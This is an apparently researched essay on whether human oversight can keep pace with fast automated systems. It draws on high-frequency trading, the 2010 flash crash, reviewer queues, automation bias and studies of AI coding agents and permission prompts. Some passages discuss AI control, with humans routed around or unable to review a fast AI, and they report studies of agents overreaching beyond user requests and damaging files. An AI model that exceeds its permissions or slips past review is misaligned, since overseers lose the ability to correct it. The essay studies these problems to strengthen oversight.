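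The argument's main illustration is a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's pace. A year at the company feels like about a week to this executive, and a decision that takes them a day holds everyone up for 50 days. In his newsletter *Import AI 435*, Jack Clark of Anthropic (2025) describes how well-meaning staff find ways around the executive so that the company can run in real time. In the delay equation, this corresponds to *k* shrinking towards zero, because the executive's corrections have less and less effect.

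Knight's router did its damage without changing its behaviour, so a limit on the size of orders would have contained it. Aguirre's company escapes by adapting, and such a limit would not stop it from reorganising itself. Some of this may already be happening. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that people at these companies review only a small part of what AI agents do, usually after other agents have reviewed it first.

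Clark finds the analogy persuasive, but Barrett and colleagues use a similar one to make a more hopeful point. They note that a chief executive is a weaker intelligence than an organisation of thousands of people, yet already controls it through layers of management. They add that AI's speed and the extent to which it can scale up deception may make it different in kind. Managers can supervise their staff partly because both work at human speed. With a much faster AI, the lower layers of management would probably have to be AI as well, so the disagreement is about whether people could trust those layers. AI Impacts lists a related objection, that AI will probably speed up risk detection and response too.

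The physical world also limits how much a fast mind can do. Sandberg (2018) notes that large mechanical devices respond slowly however fast the computer behind them is. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that even a superintelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, and for institutions that require several people to authorise an action. It concedes that purely digital settings, such as machine-speed financial transfers, may have no such physical constraint. Knight's market was one of those settings. Aguirre allows that a controllable superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers formally verified their systems and expanded the systems' abilities gradually and with extreme care.

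### Fast machines that people trust

People already rely on machines that act far faster than they can. When a driver brakes hard on a wet road, the wheels may lock and skid. Anti-lock brakes measure each wheel's speed, release the pressure on a wheel that is about to lock, and reapply it, many times a second. No driver could approve each of these actions, and drivers are safer because the brakes act without their approval.

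In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Some fighters, such as the F-16, are designed to be unstable because that makes them more agile. Without computers, the nose could swing away faster than a pilot could correct it. The computers can correct it because their delay is much shorter than the time the error takes to grow, which keeps *aT* well below 1.

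In both cases the machine's speed shortens the feedback delay. The task is also narrow. Engineers know the physics, can test the system across the conditions it will meet, and can limit what it can do. The driver decides whether to brake, and ordinary braking still works if the anti-lock system fails.

Such a system can do harm outside its tested limits. Anti-lock brakes can lengthen the stopping distance on loose gravel or fresh snow. On Boeing's 737 MAX, an automatic system repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, leading to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The pilots had switches that could disable the system, but very little time to work out what was happening.

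AI agents are harder to test in this way because they take on open-ended tasks, but operators can still limit what the agents can reach. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which gives an AI system narrow permissions, isolates it from other systems, and keeps a way to reverse its changes.

### Five questions to ask of any case

1. Does harm build faster than correction? The comparison should cover the whole feedback delay, including the time when warnings exist but nobody reads them. If the harm feeds on itself, its growth rate matters more than its size at the start.

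2. Can it be undone? Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, but not at the prices it had paid. A partial remedy of this kind reduces the harm without removing it.

3. Is its size capped in advance? A cap has to work at the speed of the system and has to block the action itself. Knight's $2 million limit did neither. A system that adapts may also find a route that the cap does not cover.

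4. Are the systems coupled? Coupling can spread harm beyond the system that caused it. In 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half the trading while the price moved by over 10%, so other traders were buying and selling at prices that its error had helped to set. Market-wide chain reactions can start in this way.

5. Do they behave alike? Seven of Knight's eight servers handled their orders correctly that morning because they were running different code from the eighth. The attempted repair gave all eight the same fault.

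## Human approval at machine pace

Knight's staff could stop SMARS, but SMARS could trade without their approval. They were humans on the loop, meaning people who watch a system act and may intervene. A human in the loop must approve each action before the system carries it out. Requiring this approval would have prevented Knight's losses, but it would also have ended automated trading at the firm. At 30 approvals an hour, one person working without a break would have needed about 15 years to approve the 4 million trades that SMARS made in 45 minutes.

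When a human on the loop falls behind, the work continues instead of pausing as it would for a human in the loop, so corrections come later and the feedback delay grows. Users of coding agents tend to move from approving actions to watching them as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%.

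### A queue with one reviewer

Suppose a reviewer can clear 30 requests an hour, or one every two minutes on average. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, and the reviewer can clear μ an hour, then

mean time to clearance = 1 / (μ − λ) hours

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 12 minutes |
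| 29 | 97% | 1 hour |
| 300 | 100% | None: the backlog grows by 270 an hour |

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, that one reviewer takes them in order, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general version in which the wait also depends on how much review times vary. If every review took exactly two minutes, the 6 minutes would fall to 4 and the hour to 31 minutes. The wait would still rise steeply near full load, because requests sometimes arrive in bunches and a reviewer who is busy 97% of the time has little spare time to clear them.

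One reviewer who receives 300 requests an hour can keep up only by spending no more than 12 seconds on each. If each review takes two minutes, 2,160 requests are still waiting after an eight-hour day, which is another nine days' work. Ten reviewers would only match the average arrival rate, and the queue would still grow. With eleven, requests would take about 3.4 minutes on average to clear, by the formula for several reviewers in *SARC* (2026). An organisation can keep humans in the loop at this pace if it will pay eleven people to review one stream of actions. It could also cap the number of requests it admits, which protects the quality of each review. But *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that if demand keeps growing at a compound rate and capacity doesn't, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of cases reviewed falls towards zero.

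How much can a reviewer catch in 12 seconds? Bartolucci and Vivo model the chance that a fault survives a review of length *r* as

*p*(*r*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞) · e^(−*κr*)

Here *p*₀ is the chance of a fault without any review, *p*∞ is the chance of a fault that no amount of review would find, and *κ* is the reviewer's skill. Suppose every fault is findable and a two-minute review catches 90% of them. A 12-second review would then catch about 21%. Skimming all 300 requests would find more than twice as many faults as carefully reading 30 chosen at random, because the first seconds of a review are the most productive in this model. In practice, a reviewer may need 20 seconds just to understand the request, and would catch nothing in 12.

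Bartolucci and Vivo also find that overloaded reviewers have good reason to check less. Every minute spent on one case delays all the cases behind it, so as the queue grows, it becomes rational to approve more cases with little scrutiny.

### Long watches and rare faults

People watching for a rare signal miss it more often the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that detection also declines as the signal becomes rarer, and that people check a machine less when it rarely fails. A reliable AI agent creates the conditions for both effects because its errors are rare.

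In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which proves little by itself because most of the commands were probably safe. The company also tested people on dangerous commands. According to the software site Hyrax, they blocked only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, because an agent that waits less gets more done.

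Reviewers on GitHub show a milder change. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, and the study did not measure code quality. Yu and colleagues suspect habit because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but better code would also need fewer comments.

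### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The AI was simulated and made far more errors than a hospital would accept, so the experiment doesn't measure how often radiologists would get bad advice in practice.

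Disagreeing with a machine also takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether time pressure makes this worse, with some studies reporting that hurried people rely on automation less.

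Automation bias does not always occur. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the effect was much weaker or absent when experts worked in their own field. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no sign that physicians were copying the AI's assessments into their notes. However, those physicians saw patients at an ordinary human pace and had to examine each one anyway.

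### Taking back control

A supervisor who notices a problem still has to take over the work, but a machine that does the routine work also removes the practice people need to step in when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as one of the "ironies of automation."

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers re-engage with an AI agent's work. Thirty-six people each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks missed, and in two others it had a fault that made the checks fail. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults, even though the instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix a hidden fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of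 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they did not, which suggests that reviewers who have to hurry will fix fewer faults.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Feedback may have helped more. Participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, though practice could also explain the improvement.

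### Twice the code, thinner review

The best evidence on overloaded review at work comes from a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

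| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

Developers did not have to undo more of their work after this shift. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This counts against the fear that quality collapses as soon as people stop reading everything. Either the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or the human comments that disappeared had not been preventing many faults.

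The reversal rate is only partial evidence of quality, because a reversal records a fault that somebody noticed and chose to undo. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss undetected defects, service incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. The number of reversals per developer rose by an estimated 40%, although total output rose faster. That increase makes things worse if harm depends on the number of bad changes rather than their share.

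Human review is also declining in AI research, where an unnoticed fault could affect later models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. For "fleet operators", the contributors with the most signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

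### Whether fast approval is a formality

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that approval becomes a formality when reviewers cannot do the work themselves or keep up with the machine. The organisation then accepts the delay of human review without getting its protection. The article's examples include military target lists and Microsoft's "digital escorts", US staff who entered changes to government cloud systems for more skilled engineers in China, often without understanding the changes they entered. The escorts show that a gap in expertise can make approval meaningless even at human speed. The article recommends slowing or narrowing the system until real review is possible, or admitting that the machine decides and designing the controls accordingly.

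However, people can judge quickly when the question is clear. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 60% of the overreach and allowed 94% of the necessary actions. They took about 8 seconds per decision, less than the 12 seconds available to the overloaded reviewer. But they made only 18 decisions, so they had little time to tire, and overreach was frequent, at more than a third of the actions.

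The design of the approval prompt also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched off approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. Hyrax notes that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but approve nearly all of its individual commands. Plans come up less often than commands and give the user more to judge.

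### Approving only what cannot be undone

A common proposal is to save human attention for irreversible actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review those that are irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued for something similar. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, reviewing only those would cut 300 requests an hour to 2.4 and give the reviewer 25 minutes for each.

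Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 cases and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. In the test, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent all 125 actions, compared with 42% when the reviewer was sent only the riskiest 64%. This improvement follows from the assumed fatigue, so the simulation shows how sending fewer actions for review could help, but it doesn't show that real reviewers behave this way.

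This all depends on sorting the actions correctly. When Turan had an AI model play three kinds of reviewer, it rated 87 of the 125 actions safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and only 45 as the "cautious" one. In a separate test by Yan, an automated classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that a user's rule should have blocked. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes how steps that are each allowed can add up to a forbidden result. An agent may have permission to read a customer list and to send email, but not to email the list to a stranger. At machine speed, a reversible mistake may also be repeated thousands of times and become very expensive to reverse. Knight could have sold back any one of its mistaken purchases at little cost, but not all of them.

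### Limits beforehand and audits afterwards

People can avoid the queue by setting limits before the system starts and checking its record later, when nobody is waiting for an answer. Automatic halts work on this principle. But people may be unwilling to commit in advance. In Yan's experiment, another group could set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. The few "never" rules blocked every action they covered. The result therefore reflects ordinary users' reluctance to set firm limits more than any weakness in the limits themselves, and a company's security staff might choose differently.

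Audits can fall behind as well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners wanted lasting records of what agents had done, but had given up reading them because of time pressure, fatigue or sheer volume. Auditing a sample works for common faults but may miss a rare disastrous one. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that oversight after the event becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI. An audit can still stop a fault from recurring, but it cannot prevent the first serious harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it, so that outsiders can see whether checking is keeping up.

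### Automated reviewers

A program can review every action at the agent's pace. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that even a mediocre automated reviewer helps, because a fault gets through only if the person and the program both miss it. If a person catches 80% of faults and a program 60%, together they miss 8%, provided their misses are independent. By the same calculation, the people in Anthropic's test and its classifier would together miss 9.5% of dangerous commands, compared with 11% for the classifier alone. Human review would therefore reduce misses by only 1.5 percentage points, and even that reduction could disappear if people relaxed because the program was there, or if both missed the same commands.

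Some monitors only pass the problem back to the user. For a third group in Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the actions first and referred doubtful ones to the user. It referred all seven cases of overreach, and users approved 46% of them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code, although overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt it.

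A monitor that can block actions on its own changes the human job more. People have to decide what it should block, test it with planted faults and study what it misses, such as the 116 dangerous commands that got past Anthropic's classifier. They can do this work at their own pace, as long as the agents and their tasks do not change faster than people can update the tests.

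## Why competitors keep paying for speed

Oversight would be easier if firms ran their systems more slowly, but a firm that slows down alone may lose business to faster rivals. The best evidence on this pressure comes from high-frequency trading, because exchanges can record each order's arrival to within a millionth of a second.

### A stale quote

A market maker is a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell a share, and earns the difference between its two prices, the spread. Suppose one offers to buy at £10.00 and sell at £10.02. Stock-index futures then jump in Chicago, and every firm that follows them can work out that the share is now worth £10.05. The market maker's offer to sell at £10.02 is out of date, or stale, so the market maker sends a message to cancel it while other firms send orders to buy.

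The exchange handles these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation comes first, nobody trades. If a rival's order comes first, the rival buys 1,000 shares for 3p less than they are worth and makes £30 at the market maker's expense. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage.

If five firms, including the market maker, are equally fast, each has a one-in-five chance of being first. The market maker therefore loses an average of £24 each time the price jumps like this. It earns only £10 on an ordinary sale of 1,000 shares (half the 2p spread), so it needs two or three ordinary trades to make up for each jump. Otherwise it has to widen its spread to cover the loss, which raises trading costs even for investors who never race.

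If all five firms double their speed, each still wins one race in five. The share price adjusts a few microseconds sooner, which hardly matters to someone who holds the share for months. But a firm that stays at the old speed while the others upgrade will win almost no races.

### Two firms and one upgrade

Suppose two firms compete for £10 million a year in sniping profits. Faster equipment costs £3 million a year. If the firms are equally fast, they split the profits; otherwise the faster firm takes everything.

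| | B does not upgrade | B upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not upgrade** | A £5m, B £5m | A £0, B £7m |
| **A upgrades** | A £7m, B £0 | A £2m, B £2m |

Whatever B does, A earns £2 million more by upgrading, and the same is true for B. Both therefore upgrade and earn £2 million each, although they would have earned £5 million each if neither had upgraded. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A shared limit would earn each firm £3 million more a year, but either could gain another £2 million by secretly breaking it, so somebody has to enforce it.

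When the next generation of equipment arrives, the firms face the same choice again. The prize hasn't grown, but each has to spend more to keep its half. In this model, the spending stops only when an upgrade costs more than half the prize.

### Shorter opportunities, similar profits

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) found this pattern in trading between Chicago and New York. It compared futures on the S&P 500 share index with a fund that tracks the same index. The two prices should move together, but over a few milliseconds they often don't, and a fast trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit per unit traded stayed at about 0.08 index points, and the number of opportunities depended mainly on market volatility.

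Competition had raised the speed a firm needed without eliminating the profits. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Traders then moved to even faster microwave links. Budish and colleagues valued this one trade at about $75 million a year, but could not determine the total value of all such trades.

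### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Aquilina and colleagues could estimate the total because they had the messages from failed attempts to trade or cancel. Ordinary market data record orders that trade or wait on the exchange's books, but leave out a sniper's failed order or a cancellation that came too late. The UK's financial regulator obtained all the messages, about 2.2 billion, for 350 large and medium-sized companies over nine weeks in 2015. The study counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade on or cancel the same quote, at least one succeeded and at least one failed, and their messages arrived too close together for anyone to have been reacting to the first.

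An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. These races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of the share's trading volume. The median winning margin was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the first loser's message had reached the exchange before the winner's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

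The average race was worth only about £2, but together the races were worth about £60 million a year in the UK. The study estimated that ending them would reduce investors' trading costs, as measured by the spread, by 17%. These figures depend heavily on how close together messages have to be to count as a race.

| Maximum gap between messages | Races per FTSE 100 share per day | Share of all trading volume | Estimated cut in trading costs | Estimated global profits in 2018 |
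|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 7% | $2.3 billion |
| Main estimate (about 200 microseconds on average) | 537 | 21% | 17% | $4.8 billion |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 42% | $8.4 billion |

The global figures are the least reliable because they depend on other stock markets working like London's. Budish had also proposed the reform that the study supports. But the study's main estimate is that the races cost about 0.4p per £100 traded, which Aquilina and colleagues consider too small for households to worry about, though significant for large investors.

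Six firms won 82% of the races and also took most of the losses, because they were usually racing each other. The most successful firm came first in 21% of races and was the first loser in another 18%. Even a leading firm wins only some of the time, but a firm that falls behind has little chance of winning.

Aquilina and colleagues hoped others would repeat their analysis in other markets, but few regulators collect the messages it requires, so later work has mostly looked for indirect signs. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) found that events in an exchange's public data often came about 29 microseconds apart, roughly the time a signal takes to travel from the exchange to a fast trader and back. This is consistent with frequent races, but the data show only the winners. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of the Chicago futures exchange CME,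 also treats races as the leading explanation for orders that arrive microseconds apart, but confirming this would require every participant's order times.

### Exchanges sell the speed

An exchange could enforce a shared limit on speed, but it may not want to. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) models exchanges that compete hard on trading fees and make their profits by selling speed, through faster data and space for traders' computers beside their own. An exchange that ended the race would lose that income, so it has less reason to reform than investors would like.

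A dispute at Eurex, a large European derivatives exchange, shows how small a speed advantage can be worth fighting over. Celent's *Déjà Queue* reports that Mosaic Finance, a French trading firm, accuses competitors of constantly sending corrupted data packets that they can turn into orders the instant news arrives. Mosaic says the technique saves 3.2 nanoseconds, in which light travels about a metre, and has diverted €75–100 million a year from other traders since 2022. It also says the technique requires three times the usual number of connections to the exchange, at €72,000 a year each, which would give Eurex a reason to tolerate it.

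Eurex calls the allegations unfounded. It later changed how it counts messages, and Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* reports that people in the industry saw this as a ban on the technique. According to Slashdot's *High-Speed Traders Are Feuding*, Mosaic's founder said, "An arms race is OK, but you must use legal weapons."

### Changing the rules of the race

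Budish, Cramton and Shim blame the race for speed on the rule that exchanges handle orders one at a time, which rewards whoever is first even when everyone learns the news at the same moment. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for perhaps a tenth of a second, then matches them at a single price.

In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its £10.02 offer before the auction. If it failed to cancel, the snipers would have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards £10.05 and give most of the gain back to the market maker. A 10-microsecond lead would help only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, which would happen one time in 10,000. In a letter to US regulators, Budish, Cramton and Shim also argued that batching would make small flash crashes less likely, because more shares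 would be on offer near the current price.

The 17% saving is still a prediction, because there has been no clean test of this idea in a real market. The Taiwan Stock Exchange held auctions every five seconds until March 2020, but it switched to continuous trading during the pandemic's market turmoil, which makes before-and-after comparisons difficult. Cboe Europe runs auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second alongside continuous trading, so firms can still race on the continuous market.

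A speed bump, which deliberately delays messages, is a smaller change. IEX, which became a US stock exchange in 2016, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a long coil of fibre-optic cable. If a delay applies equally to everyone, the same firm still arrives first. IEX's delay helps because the exchange updates the prices of certain orders without waiting, so they are no longer stale when a sniper's order arrives. Other designs delay only the orders that would trade against a quote, which gives market makers time to cancel. Critics object that this also lets market makers withdraw offers that genuine investors were trying to accept.

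The former American Stock Exchange tried a 350-microsecond delay from 2017 to 2019. *Data-driven measures of high-frequency trading* (2024) reports that fast trading there fell after the change, but cites another study that found wider spreads. The delay may have widened spreads by also slowing market makers' updates. Reducing fast trading therefore does not by itself make trading cheaper.

### The case for fast trading

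Defenders of high-frequency trading point out that it made trading cheaper. By the late 2000s, fast automated firms had taken over most market making. The survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the early evidence as largely favourable, since algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. CFA Institute's *French Market Authority Report on High-Frequency Trading* (2017) says that regulators outside the US, including Australia's and France's, mostly found a neutral or positive effect on market quality.

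Speed can narrow spreads because a market maker that cancels stale quotes quickly loses less to snipers, the traders who race to trade against those quotes, and can offer better prices. In London, however, snipers won about 90% of the races and cancellations won the rest. In these races, four of the six leading firms took about five times as much from other traders' quotes as they supplied through their own, while the other two supplied more than they took.

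Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before traders were competing over microseconds. The evidence that markets benefited from replacing people with computers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they benefited from the latest few microseconds of speed. Batch auctions would remove the advantage of those microseconds while keeping trading computerized.

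### Other contests

In the payoff table, the faster firm takes the whole prize. Suppose instead that it takes a share *w*. Upgrading then earns a firm an extra (*w* − ½) × £10 million, whatever its rival does, and still costs £3 million, so it is profitable only if *w* is above 80%. If a slightly faster firm got 60% of the business, upgrading would bring in an extra £1 million and cost £3 million, so neither firm would upgrade.

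The model therefore applies only to contests where a small lead wins most of the prize. Trading in dark pools, private venues that don't display their orders, is one example. Some dark pools fill orders at prices copied from public exchanges, and these prices can be slightly out of date. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites a finding that high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96–99% of trades at out-of-date prices. Early access to market-moving news may be another example. In July 2026, Techdirt's *high frequency trading* page reported that Donald Trump's media company would sell faster delivery of posts from its ten most influential accounts, including Trump's.

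In many contests, a small lead in speed is not decisive. A software company that releases a feature a week after its rival may lose few customers, and an army that decides faster than its opponent may gain little if it decides badly. Competitors can still act and spend as if a small lead were decisive.

Racing to adapt strategies can create more value than racing to react. A strategy that predicts company earnings better makes prices more accurate, while reacting to public news 5 microseconds sooner adds almost nothing. A new strategy may also keep a firm ahead for months if rivals can't copy it, whereas a rival can catch up in a reaction race by buying the same equipment. The profits from a better strategy can then fund research into the next one.

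A trading firm can gain speed by buying a faster network link and running the same tested program over it, but to change its strategy more often, it may cut back on testing and approval. That raises the risk of faults, and other people may bear much of that risk. If outsiders bore the whole £3 million cost in the table, upgrading would gain each firm £5 million instead of £2 million. Both would upgrade and earn £5 million each, the same as if neither had. The firms would have no financial reason to agree on a limit, so the pressure for one would have to come from the people who bear the risk.

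Batch auctions would not help with this, because the race takes place inside firms, where no exchange can hold every change until the next auction. The compulsory cooling-off period that Amodei proposed for new AI models would work more like a uniform speed bump, because the company that finished training first would still start on the next model first. A uniform delay achieves little by itself in trading, but in AI development it would give outsiders time to examine each model.

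## Flash crashes among rule-based trading programs

Competition has filled markets with programs that react within microseconds, often to each other's orders. When programs are coupled, so that the output of one directly triggers the actions of another, they can produce a runaway that drives prices to levels none of their owners intended. This can happen even when each program follows a sensible rule and none is faulty. Knight Capital's loss, by contrast, began with a fault in one firm's software.

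A flash crash is a steep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes. The best-known one happened on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them in the next twenty. At its lowest it was down almost 1,000 points on the day, or about 9%.

### The afternoon of 6 May

The standard account is a joint report by staff of the SEC and the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released on 30 September 2010. It is listed in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its main findings.

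Investors were already worried about Greek government debt. Prices were unusually volatile, and fewer orders than usual were waiting on the exchanges' books. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its large share portfolio against further falls. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

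The seller used a program set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went. This rule is usually reasonable because heavy trading tends to mean that many people want to buy, so a seller who keeps to a small share of it should not move the price much.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, investors who wanted the contracts, and arbitrageurs, who bought futures and sold the matching shares at the same time. High-frequency traders rarely hold contracts for long, and within minutes they were trying to sell what they had just bought, in competition with the fund's program. From 2:41 to the end of 2:44, the E-mini fell about 3%. The arbitrageurs' selling spread the fall to the share market, where a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 also lost about 3%.

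By then few other buyers were left, and the fast traders passed the same contracts back and forth. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

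At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms' systems had paused automatically when prices moved too far, and some firms stayed out while they checked their data. Falling prices set off stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell if a share drops to a certain price. Brokers that normally filled small investors' orders themselves sent them to the exchanges instead. Some of these orders met only stub quotes, placeholders at prices so far from the market that nobody had expected them to be used. According to CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after futures had begun to recover.

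The New York Stock Exchange's own safeguard slowed trading in shares whose prices moved too fast. But those shares also traded on other exchanges, so orders went to venues with fewer buyers, where prices fell further. The E-mini traded in only one place, so a pause there stopped all of its trading.

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:00 most shares had returned to normal prices, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the drop.

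### The volume loop

The fund's program and the fast traders formed a loop:

1. The program sells contracts to fast traders.
2. The fast traders resell them to each other within seconds.
3. The reselling raises the trading volume.
4. The program sells 9% of a larger number, so it sells faster.

A simple model shows when such a loop runs away. Suppose unrelated trading comes to *B* contracts a minute, and every contract the program sells leads to *m* trades, counting the first sale and all the resales. If last minute's volume was *V*, then

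next minute's volume = *B* + 0.09 · *m* · *V*

If 0.09 × *m* is less than 1, which means *m* is below about 11, volume settles at *B* / (1 − 0.09*m*). Above that threshold, volume keeps growing. The table uses a *B* of 10,000.

| Trades per contract sold (*m*) | Volume per minute settles at | Program sells per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,989 | 989 |
| 5 | 18,182 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9,000 |
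| 12 | Never settles; grows by more than 8% a minute | Grows with volume |

A few extra resales matter much more when *m* is near the limit than when it is small. Doubling *m* from 5 to 10 makes the program sell more than five times as fast.

The real figures suggest a similar acceleration. Up to the pause, the program sold an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute. If the 27,000 contracts that fast traders exchanged in those last seconds were 49% of the volume, the total was about 55,000 in 15 seconds. A full minute at that pace would have led the program to sell about 20,000 in the next one. (If the figures count both the buyer's and the seller's side of each trade, it would be half that.)

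The program was flawed because it used trading volume as a stand-in for demand. Resales add to volume without adding anyone who wants to keep the contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of all the short-term intermediaries, fast and slow, never exceeded 6,000 contracts over the four days they studied, while the fund was trying to sell more than twelve times that number.

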